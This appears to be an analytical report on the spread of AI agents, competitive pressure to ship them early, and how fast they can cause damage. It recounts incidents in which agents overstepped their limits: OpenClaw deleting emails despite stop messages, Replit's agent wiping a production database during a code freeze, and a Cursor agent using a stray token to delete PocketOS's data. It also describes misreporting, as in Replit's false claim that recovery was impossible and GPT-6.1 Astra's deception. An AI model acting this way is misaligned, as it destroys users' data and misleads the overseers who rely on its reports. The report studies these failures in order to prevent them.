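Adding copies is also cheap, because a firm with an agent that can process invoices can run a hundred of them without training each one. Each copy still costs money to run, since providers usually charge by the token, a short fragment of text that the model reads or writes, and agents use a lot of tokens. About one in ten respondents to McKinsey's survey said that costs had constrained their organisation's use of agents. Michael Chui, one of the survey's authors, says that token use has risen faster than token prices have fallen. These costs slow heavy use more than adoption, because a firm can try an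 agent for very little money.

Suppliers can also add an agent to existing software through an update, reaching all their customers at once. In DSIT's survey, 59% of the businesses that gave their investment plans intended to build AI into tools or systems they already had.

Finally, individuals can adopt agents without asking their employer. The ONS found that 55% of working people in Great Britain used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes the self-employed and people's own studies. In the United States, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms had adopted it in a business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* confirms that workers sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it. DSIT acknowledges that its interviews with technology managers could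 not detect such "shadow" use. Business surveys are therefore likely to miss some agents that management has not examined.

### OpenClaw

The clearest example of individual adoption is OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose code anyone can download and modify for free. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, released it in November 2025 as a weekend project under a different name. The user installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model and sends it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp. It can read and write files, run commands, control a web browser and handle email, and it can start itself on a schedule to check for tasks. Users add abilities by downloading "skills", packages of instructions and code that other people have written.

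At the end of January 2026, Steinberger announced that the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and had attracted two million visitors in a week. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it. Censys, a company that scans the internet, had more direct evidence of use. The number of copies it could reach from the public internet rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. The total number of copies was presumably higher, because careful owners would have hidden theirs from such scans.

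Security problems followed within days. Researchers found a flaw that let an attacker take over a user's agent if the user clicked a malicious link, and the project released a fix at the end of January. The security company Koi Security then examined 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public library and found 341 malicious ones, many of which tried to trick users into installing software that steals passwords. People have long hidden malicious code in downloads, but OpenClaw's users had often already given the program access to their email, files and accounts.

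Some of the damage occurred without an attacker. In February, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described asking OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait. It began deleting emails and continued despite messages from Yue's phone telling it to stop, so Yue ran to the computer to shut it down. The approval requirement existed only as a sentence in the conversation. If the scaffolding had enforced it, the agent would still have needed approval after losing the instruction.

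Wired reported in February that Meta and other technology firms had restricted OpenClaw on work computers because of these risks. That was a fast response by corporate standards, but the agent had already been spreading for weeks.

### The case that diffusion is slow

The best-known argument against rapid diffusion comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI models, the products that companies build with them, and the changes that people and institutions make in order to use those products. They expect these changes to take decades in much of the economy, however fast the models improve.

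Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where errors can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 tools used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they might commit a crime, and found that nearly all relied on decades-old statistical methods. Simple methods are easier to check and to explain to a regulator. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make institutions cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to extend an AI system's freedom gradually, as makers of self-driving cars have done, because a system that makes expensive mistakes is bad for business.

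Their second reason applies even where mistakes do little harm. Factories took around 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners had also redesigned the building, the production line and the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI will need similar reorganisation. They also warn against measuring adoption by how many people have tried a product. One survey in 2024 found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but its results implied that the technology assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

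If they are right, surveys should show many trials, little wide use and the most caution about unsupervised action, and the figures roughly fit that pattern. Agents are most common in IT, knowledge work and software, where people can often test or undo the agents' work. In DSIT's survey, agentic AI was the type of AI most likely to face significant barriers, at 32%, compared with 18% for text generation. Three-quarters of the executives in IBM's survey said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI. Even McKinsey, which has an incentive to encourage its clients, concludes that adoption "tends to move more slowly than the technology does" because organisations can absorb only so much change.

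The pace of growth fits the comparison with electric motors less well, because motors spread more slowly. Large organisations that were scaling agents rose from roughly a quarter to two-fifths of McKinsey's respondents in one year, and the share of UK businesses using any AI nearly tripled in under three years. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that these figures still only count users and that the depth of use has barely changed, since the ONS found that the average business using AI had gone from 1.4 types of AI technology to only 1.6. That is a fair reply for now, but it rests on data about AI in general, and there is not yet an official series on agents to test it.

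EY's survey is harder to reconcile with their view that firms will withhold authority from a system until it has proved reliable. If EY's figures are even roughly right, many firms have let agents make important decisions before being able to monitor them properly. Some firms may be responding to competitors, and others may not know what their agents can do.

Average adoption rates also matter less for risk than for productivity. A technology has to reach most firms before it changes national output, but an agent can do serious damage at a single firm that gave it too much access. Large organisations are adopting agents fastest, and they hold more data and serve more people than the typical business in an official survey. In the Census data, 18% of firms use AI, but the share rises to 32% when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by their number of employees.

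Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best where an institution makes the decision and bears the consequences of a mistake. A hospital that wants an agent to prescribe drugs will have to satisfy lawyers, regulators and its own doctors, which will probably take years. But thousands of people gave OpenClaw their passwords in the last week of January without any such review.

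## Why does competition push companies to release and rely on agents early?

Nobody had to approve OpenClaw before people installed it. At companies, managers usually decide when an agent is ready to sell or how closely to supervise it, but they also have to think about their rivals. Extra testing takes time, and a competitor that skips it may reach the customers first. Companies can therefore end up taking more risk than any of them would like, even if they all understand the danger.

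### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers have each built an agent and must decide whether to ship it now or test it for another three months. If both test, they share the market and each earns 10. If both ship early, they still share the market, but failures and repairs reduce their earnings to 6 each. If only one ships early, it takes most of the customers and earns 12, while the developer that tested earns 3. With these made-up numbers, each developer earns more by shipping early whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both tested than if both shipped early.

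| A developer's choice | Earnings if the rival tests | Earnings if the rival ships early |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 10 | 3 |
| Ship early | 12 | 6 |
| Ship early and pay a liability cost of 4 | 8 | 2 |

Without the liability cost, a developer that ships early earns 12 instead of 10 if its rival tests, and 6 instead of 3 if its rival ships early. Shipping early is each developer's best choice whatever the other does, so both ship early and earn 6, when both would have earned 10 by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about the risks wouldn't help, because the payoffs already include the cost of failures. A promise to test wouldn't help much either, since each developer could earn 2 more by breaking it.

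Now suppose the law makes any developer that ships early pay 4 for the harm it causes. Shipping early then earns 8 if the rival tests and 2 if it doesn't, and testing earns more in both cases. Both developers therefore test, each earns 10, and neither pays anything. The payment must exceed 3 to guarantee this. If it is between 2 and 3, each developer earns more by doing whatever its rival does. A credible agreement could then keep both testing, since neither would gain by breaking it.

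The dilemma assumes that a developer earns more by shipping while its rival tests (12) than when both test (10). If buyers avoided badly tested agents, the 12 might fall below 10, and two developers that were both testing would have no reason to stop. Real developers also compete over many releases, so the expectation that a rival will ship early next time may discourage a developer from doing so now.

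### More rivals, and what they know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race among several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
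- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest value of capability minus precautions (*c* − *s*) wins the race, so a team can make up for weaker capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. When *μ* is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

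Consider teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, because it scores *s* on average when it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) when a rival does. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss:

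*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this exceeds 1, they choose complete safety. With *μ* at 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With *μ* at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

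| Teams and enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this example, adding more teams raises the danger in every column. Greater enmity also raises it, except in the case of two ignorant teams, who take full precautions at both levels of enmity.

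Knowing how capable they or their rivals are can make teams less careful. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to skip precautions, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead, whereas one that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. Teams without this information can't adjust their precautions in response to it.

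However, extra teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Teams that know everyone's capability can also be safer than teams that know only their own when *μ* and enmity are both low.

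These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes one race, one winner and a disaster that ruins everybody. In practice, companies release agents repeatedly, several can succeed at once, and most failures hurt only the owner or some customers. The model's logic applies best where a small lead is very valuable and a company can gain one by cutting safety. Developers competing to have the best agent may be in roughly that position, and they publish benchmark scores that show how close the race is.

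Researchers also disagree about whether the threat of a catastrophe should by itself hold racers back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In this model, the shared catastrophe doesn't affect when each racer chooses to move. Intuitively, a disaster that hurts everyone equally, whoever causes it, makes leading and following worse by the same amount. Safety testing still puts a racer at a disadvantage because it slows the racer down.

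*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which mainly considers races between states, argues instead that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's, because the dangers are much greater than supporters of a race admit and cooperation has further benefits.

Much of this disagreement seems to depend on whether one company could make a catastrophe less likely by slowing down. A leader far ahead of everyone else could, but a company with four close rivals might reasonably expect one of them to release a similar system anyway.

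### An experiment with volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited volunteers online and paired them up, with each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won a prize much larger than the payments for each round, and tied players shared it.

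A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the version of the game. One who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Unsafe could be tempting even in the 90% version, because a single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe, and in a nine-round race that move carried only a 10% risk of losing the winnings.

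Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to take fewer risks in the 90% version than in the 60% version, and expected each player's general attitude to risk, measured separately, to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% version later.

In a search for other patterns across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest was imitation. When a player had just chosen Safe in a level race, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by 84% to 90%, depending on the analysis.

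The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title refers to it. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimates instead link being further behind with a lower chance of choosing Unsafe.

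Even the result on imitation needs a new experiment to confirm it, because patterns that researchers find after their predictions fail are more likely to be due to chance. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that their analysis doesn't isolate cause and effect. Companies may also behave differently from volunteers in a short online game, because they have lawyers, directors and a reputation to protect.

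The failed prediction about risk matters for the liability argument because a setback that wipes out the winner's earnings works much like a penalty. Raising the setback's maximum probability from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, although in theory it should have. Among the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han analysed, starting with Safe and then copying the rival is the only equilibrium at 90%, whereas starting with Unsafe is an equilibrium at 60%. Perhaps the players paid more attention to a rival they could see than to a risk they would face only at the end. If managers do the same, liability may have to be larger or more certain than the two-developer game suggests.

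At least one developer, OpenAI, has a policy that makes its precautions depend partly on what its rivals do. In an updated safety framework in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. This doesn't show that OpenAI has ever lowered a requirement for this reason.

### Human review becomes the bottleneck

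Businesses that use agents face a similar choice about how much to check. Suppose a programmer takes four hours to write a change to a program and a colleague takes one hour to review it. If an agent can write the change in minutes, review is nearly all the human work left. A firm that reviews everything can make about five times as many changes with the same staff, but a firm that stops reviewing isn't limited by its reviewers' time. So as agents get faster and cheaper, a firm gives up more output by having people review every change.

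*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output within a year with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

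The company reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the total number grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The company coped mainly by using AI to review the work. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human review also became less thorough. Reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

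These percentages understate the change because there were 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, the number that received a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 39 to about 65, and the number that received no human review grew about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the human review had been unnecessary. But these measures can miss security flaws, outages and code that is hard to maintain. A rare, serious error would hardly affect these measures. Such errors matter most when an agent has wide permissions.

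The study covers one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, which probably made it easier to raise output. The pressure came from the company's own target, so the study doesn't show that a rival caused the decline in review. But any firm that rewards the number of changes rather than the care taken over them could have the same problem. A firm trying to match a faster competitor has a strong reason to set such a target.

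More reliable AI may not solve this, because a reviewer who finds an error once a year, rather than every day, may stop reading closely. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Bastani and Cachon as showing that motivating people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. A firm could therefore have good reasons to reduce oversight at each stage and still be unprepared for a rare failure.

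### What a model of layoffs implies for safety

*The AI Layoff Trap* is mainly about jobs, but its reasoning helps explain why companies might all take a risk that leaves them worse off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider an industry whose workers are also its customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves money, but the worker then has less to spend, so every firm in the industry loses some sales.

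Suppose a worker costs 100 and an AI system can do the same job for 30, saving the firm 70. The worker makes up 30% of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If the industry has seven equal firms, the one that replaced the worker loses only 5 of those sales. It gains 65 overall, while the seven firms together gain only 35.

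In the model, each further task is harder to automate than the last. Automating a task saves a firm *s* but costs the industry *ℓ* in lost sales, which the *N* firms share equally. Each firm therefore keeps automating until the difficulty of the next task would cost it *s* − *ℓ*/*N*. The firms would earn the most together if they stopped at *s* − *ℓ*. In the example, each of the seven firms automates nearly twice as much as they would choose jointly.

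A monopolist would bear the whole loss from automating, so it would stop at the right point. Each additional rival widens the gap between that point and how much firms actually automate. More productive AI also widens the gap, because each firm automates partly to take customers from the others, even though none gains market share if they all do it. Voluntary restraint fails because each firm would profit by breaking an agreement, and its rivals can't easily verify how much it has automated. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. In the example, the tax would be 30 per task, equal to the part of the loss that falls on the other six firms.

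The result about jobs depends on how much of their lost income displaced workers recover. If they recover all of it, the gap disappears, and if they move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little.

A firm that removes an approval step keeps all the time it saves, but some of the damage from a mistake may fall on customers, other businesses or the public. The firm then has too little reason to keep the step, even if its managers estimate the risk correctly.

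The model's arithmetic applies less well to agents, because lost sales in the model are certain and spread evenly across an industry, while accidents are uncertain and have particular victims. If an agent deletes its owner's only database, the owner bears most of the loss and so has a strong reason to be careful. But the owner may bear only a small part of the loss if the agent leaks customers' medical records, even if the owner is a monopolist. So the number of rivals may matter less for safety than who is harmed.

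An automation tax works because it makes each firm pay the costs it imposes on others, and liability for accidents could do the same. Warning firms about the shared danger leaves each with the same incentive to ignore it.

### How developers rank the risks of agents

Agent developers seem to pay most attention to risks that could hurt their product. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their agent and explained the order. The researchers then counted how many developers mentioned each reason for prioritizing a risk and each obstacle to dealing with risks.

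| Reason to give a risk priority | Developers (of 35) | Obstacle to reducing risks | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would make the agent worse at its task | 14 | The engineering work is costly | 22 |
| It would put users off | 13 | Another team is responsible | 15 |
| It could cause a severe failure in live use | 12 | Safeguards make the agent perform worse | 12 |
| It could break regulations | 11 | Other business priorities compete | 10 |
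| It matters to clients or current business goals | 9 | There isn't enough time | 9 |

Broader harms such as job losses received less attention. Some developers worried about leaks of personal data, and one prioritized that risk because clients were always concerned about it. Another postponed addressing the risk that an agent would exploit users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map". These choices fit the idea that firms act on the part of a harm that affects them.

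Safeguards can also make an agent less attractive to buyers. Developers reduced risks by adding approval steps, limiting the tools an agent could call and replacing its choices with fixed procedures, all of which made the product less agentic. One developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". A company that removes these limits can offer an agent that does more, though a failure could end that advantage.

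However, the interviews are only weak evidence that competition causes the problem. Engineering cost, the most common obstacle, would exist without rivals, as would confusion about which team is responsible. Only nine of the 35 developers mentioned time pressure, and some of that pressure may not have come from competitors. All 35 worked at one large company and had experience reducing risks, so developers elsewhere may be less careful.

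### When caution pays

The IBM interviews also show how competition can make agents safer. Developers wanted to fix errors, unpredictable behaviour and actions they couldn't explain, because these problems drive users away. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argues similarly for OpenAI that the United States won't benefit from leading in AI if people don't trust the technology enough to use it. OpenAI has an interest in appearing responsible, so what it has given up for safety is better evidence of its commitment than its public statements.

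In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It also put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the security work as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for training or for serving customers.

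Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI then confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human assistance (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It cancelled the more capable agent because it was harder to trust.

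This is good evidence against the view that developers will release anything to keep up. It is also what we would expect if customers value reliability, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. In this case, commercial interest and safety were at least partly aligned.

The decision may also have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, so it still had new products to sell. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). The same decision would be harder for a developer that had fallen behind and had nothing else to offer. There is some evidence that commercial pressure has weakened caution before. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic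 Risk* notes that several prominent safety researchers left leading AI developers in 2024, citing concerns that release schedules were taking precedence over safety.

Buyers can reward reliability only when they can see it. They will soon notice if an agent keeps booking the wrong flight, but they may never learn that an agent has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of destroying their files. Buyers also have little reason to pay extra for safeguards that protect other people. Competition therefore probably improves everyday reliability much more than it reduces rare failures or harm to outsiders.

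### May rivals agree to slow down?

If developers would all prefer to test for longer but none wants to do so alone, they could try to agree on a longer testing period. But US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Rivals that promise each other to delay better products could look like a cartel, since customers would wait longer and have less choice. Still, companies in many industries lawfully develop safety standards together.

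In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

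OpenAI had taken that position nine days before the lawsuit. Lehane wrote that the company would work with other leading developers on safety standards "with or without government support", and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Standards on when to slow or stop are much closer to a limit on output than a common testing method would be.

A waiver could encourage useful safety talks that companies may otherwise avoid for fear of being sued. But it could also let the leading developers use those talks to protect their position, for example by agreeing on a pace that suits them or on rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a waiver for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators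 could use guidance to tell companies which discussions are legally safe without giving them general permission to coordinate.

Even a lawful agreement might fail, because each side in the two-developer game gains by breaking a promise to test unless early shipping already carries a penalty. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find a similar weakness in partial agreements, where the companies that join still ignore the harm they do to those outside. An agreement among a few American developers would also leave out foreign companies and those that publish their models for anyone to use.

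The information companies share can also ease or increase the pressure to release early. Sharing test methods or details of accidents could help every developer build safer agents, and knowing that a rival is also testing makes it easier to delay a release. But if Armstrong and colleagues are right, developers that learn how close their rivals are to a better product may take more risks. It would therefore be safer for companies to discuss their precautions without revealing their progress.

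A legal requirement to test would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of a private agreement. It would also apply to companies that would never have joined voluntarily. Lehane asks Congress to impose national requirements on the few developers of the most capable systems and to exempt start-ups and smaller developers, which would limit the burden on small companies. But Lehane also expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's most capable systems, so some developers outside the rules could eventually sell agents as powerful as those that prompted the rules.

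## Why can an agent do damage before anyone can respond?

Even if a firm released an agent too early or misjudged it, someone may still be able to stop a mistake before it does much harm. How long they have depends on how fast the agent does damage and how much it can reach. In the two best-documented accidents, neither of which involved an attacker, the agent deleted a live database before its owner could respond.

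### A simple model of damage

When an agent repeats a harmful action, the damage is roughly:

*D* = *r* × *h* × *t*, up to a maximum of *R*

- *r* is the rate of harmful actions, such as the number per second.
- *h* is the harm that each one does.
- *t* is the response time, from the first harmful action until someone stops the agent.
- *R* is the agent's reach.

A report from September 2026 supplies some numbers. A developer wrote on Reddit, in a post since deleted, that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. That is about 468 files a second. Suppose that the agent worked at a steady rate and that these were all the files it could reach. The loss would then depend on the response time as follows:

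| Response time | Files lost |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 468 |
| 10 seconds | about 4,700 |
| 30 seconds | about 14,000 |
| 1 minute | about 28,000 |
| 103 seconds or longer | 48,218 |

Even a quick response could take thirty seconds, because someone has to notice that files are disappearing, work out which program is responsible and shut it down. After 103 seconds all the files are gone, so a team that cuts its response time from ten minutes to five still saves none of them. A person could not have approved the deletions one by one either, since even one second per file would take more than 13 hours.

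The evidence for this case is one person's post. A second TechRadar article, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), adds that the agent apologised, but the apology doesn't confirm the numbers. The speed is plausible, though, because an ordinary computer can delete hundreds of small files a second, whether a person or an agent gives the command.

A delay in any part of the response can give an agent time to do damage. When Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent began deleting emails, Yue noticed quickly and knew what to do, but messages sent from a phone didn't stop it.

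The model leaves out two things that mattered a great deal in practice. A single action can do all the damage at once, in which case a faster response doesn't help. The model also measures damage before any repair, but a good backup can reduce a disaster to a few hours of disruption.

### Replit's deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit, a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software for the user. He had spent nine days using the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a press account reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post. Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning to change nothing, and later returned to find the database empty. It had held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190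 companies (Fortune, 2025).

The agent was working on the development side, where programmers test changes, but it also had access to the production database, which holds the live data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model. Masad responded to complaints about it by promising a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code, which they would probably not have needed if the freeze had actually blocked changes.

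The agent then made recovery harder. When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, it told him this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried anyway, and "the rollback did work", according to a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025). If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent even though the data was recoverable.

Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. According to NDTV (2025), Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

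Reports of the incident differ. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while the account on the Alicante blog credits Replit. NDTV describes what was lost as a code base, and Fortune describes it as a database. The agent wrote "I destroyed months of work in seconds", which seems inconsistent with a nine-day-old project, although Lemkin may have collected some of the contacts earlier.

Several news stories also presented the agent's explanations as admissions. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and it rated its own failure 95 out of 100 on a scale of catastrophe. But a language model can produce a convincing explanation of an earlier action even if something else caused it. The agent also gave a false answer about the rollback, which is a good reason to trust logs over anything it writes afterwards.

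### How PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the company lost its live database on Friday, 24 April 2026.

PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found a mismatch in the login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, stored the volume on its servers.

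To do this, the agent needed a token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. The token, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains, also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent sent a single command to delete the volume. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

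Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That is fast for a small company on a Friday afternoon, but all the damage had been done more than nine minutes earlier. Only a safeguard that blocked the command or made it reversible could have helped.

The PocketOS case shows how easily a firm can misjudge an agent's reach. The agent could use any key it could find on the machine, including a token, and PocketOS didn't know what that token could do. Crane wrote that the company would never have stored it if it had known.

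The agent also had written rules against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, which Crane says came from both Cursor and PocketOS's own project settings. But like Lemkin's code freeze, the rules were text for the model to read, and nothing in the scaffolding enforced them. Crane also cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged this, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent.

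The backups seemed to have disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway restored the data about two days after the deletion, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the command had only made the backups look unavailable, and that the company keeps further copies off-site in case of disaster. Railway also changed the command so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as they already could on its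 website. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

The lasting harm was therefore much smaller than the first headlines suggested. It was mainly a weekend of emergency work, much of it done by rental companies that had no say in whether PocketOS used an agent.

Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control of an account. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that more limited tokens existed, though the setup process didn't make it obvious which to choose. Crane also complained that Railway's chief executive had not responded publicly, but the same post quotes the chief executive's reply on X that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

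Some news coverage was wrong. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) states that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor's developer was a separate company, Anysphere. Mallett also describes a 30-hour outage. According to Crane's post, Railway had gone 30 hours without saying whether it could recover the data, but by then PocketOS was already running on its old backup.

The mistake about Cursor matters because four companies contributed to the loss. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor's developer built the scaffolding around it, Railway accepted the command, and PocketOS kept a powerful key where the agent could find it. Treating Anthropic and Cursor's developer as one company makes it unclear whether the model or the scaffolding should have stopped the deletion.

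### The television series that an agent probably didn't delete

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to begin on 22 November. Its sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the programme. English-language outlets quickly picked up the story, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

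Örn (2026) reported in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed human error and a failed backup, and denied that an AI agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026) pointed out in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that this did not rule out AI being involved in some other way. A few days later, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 had investigated and found no AI involvement.

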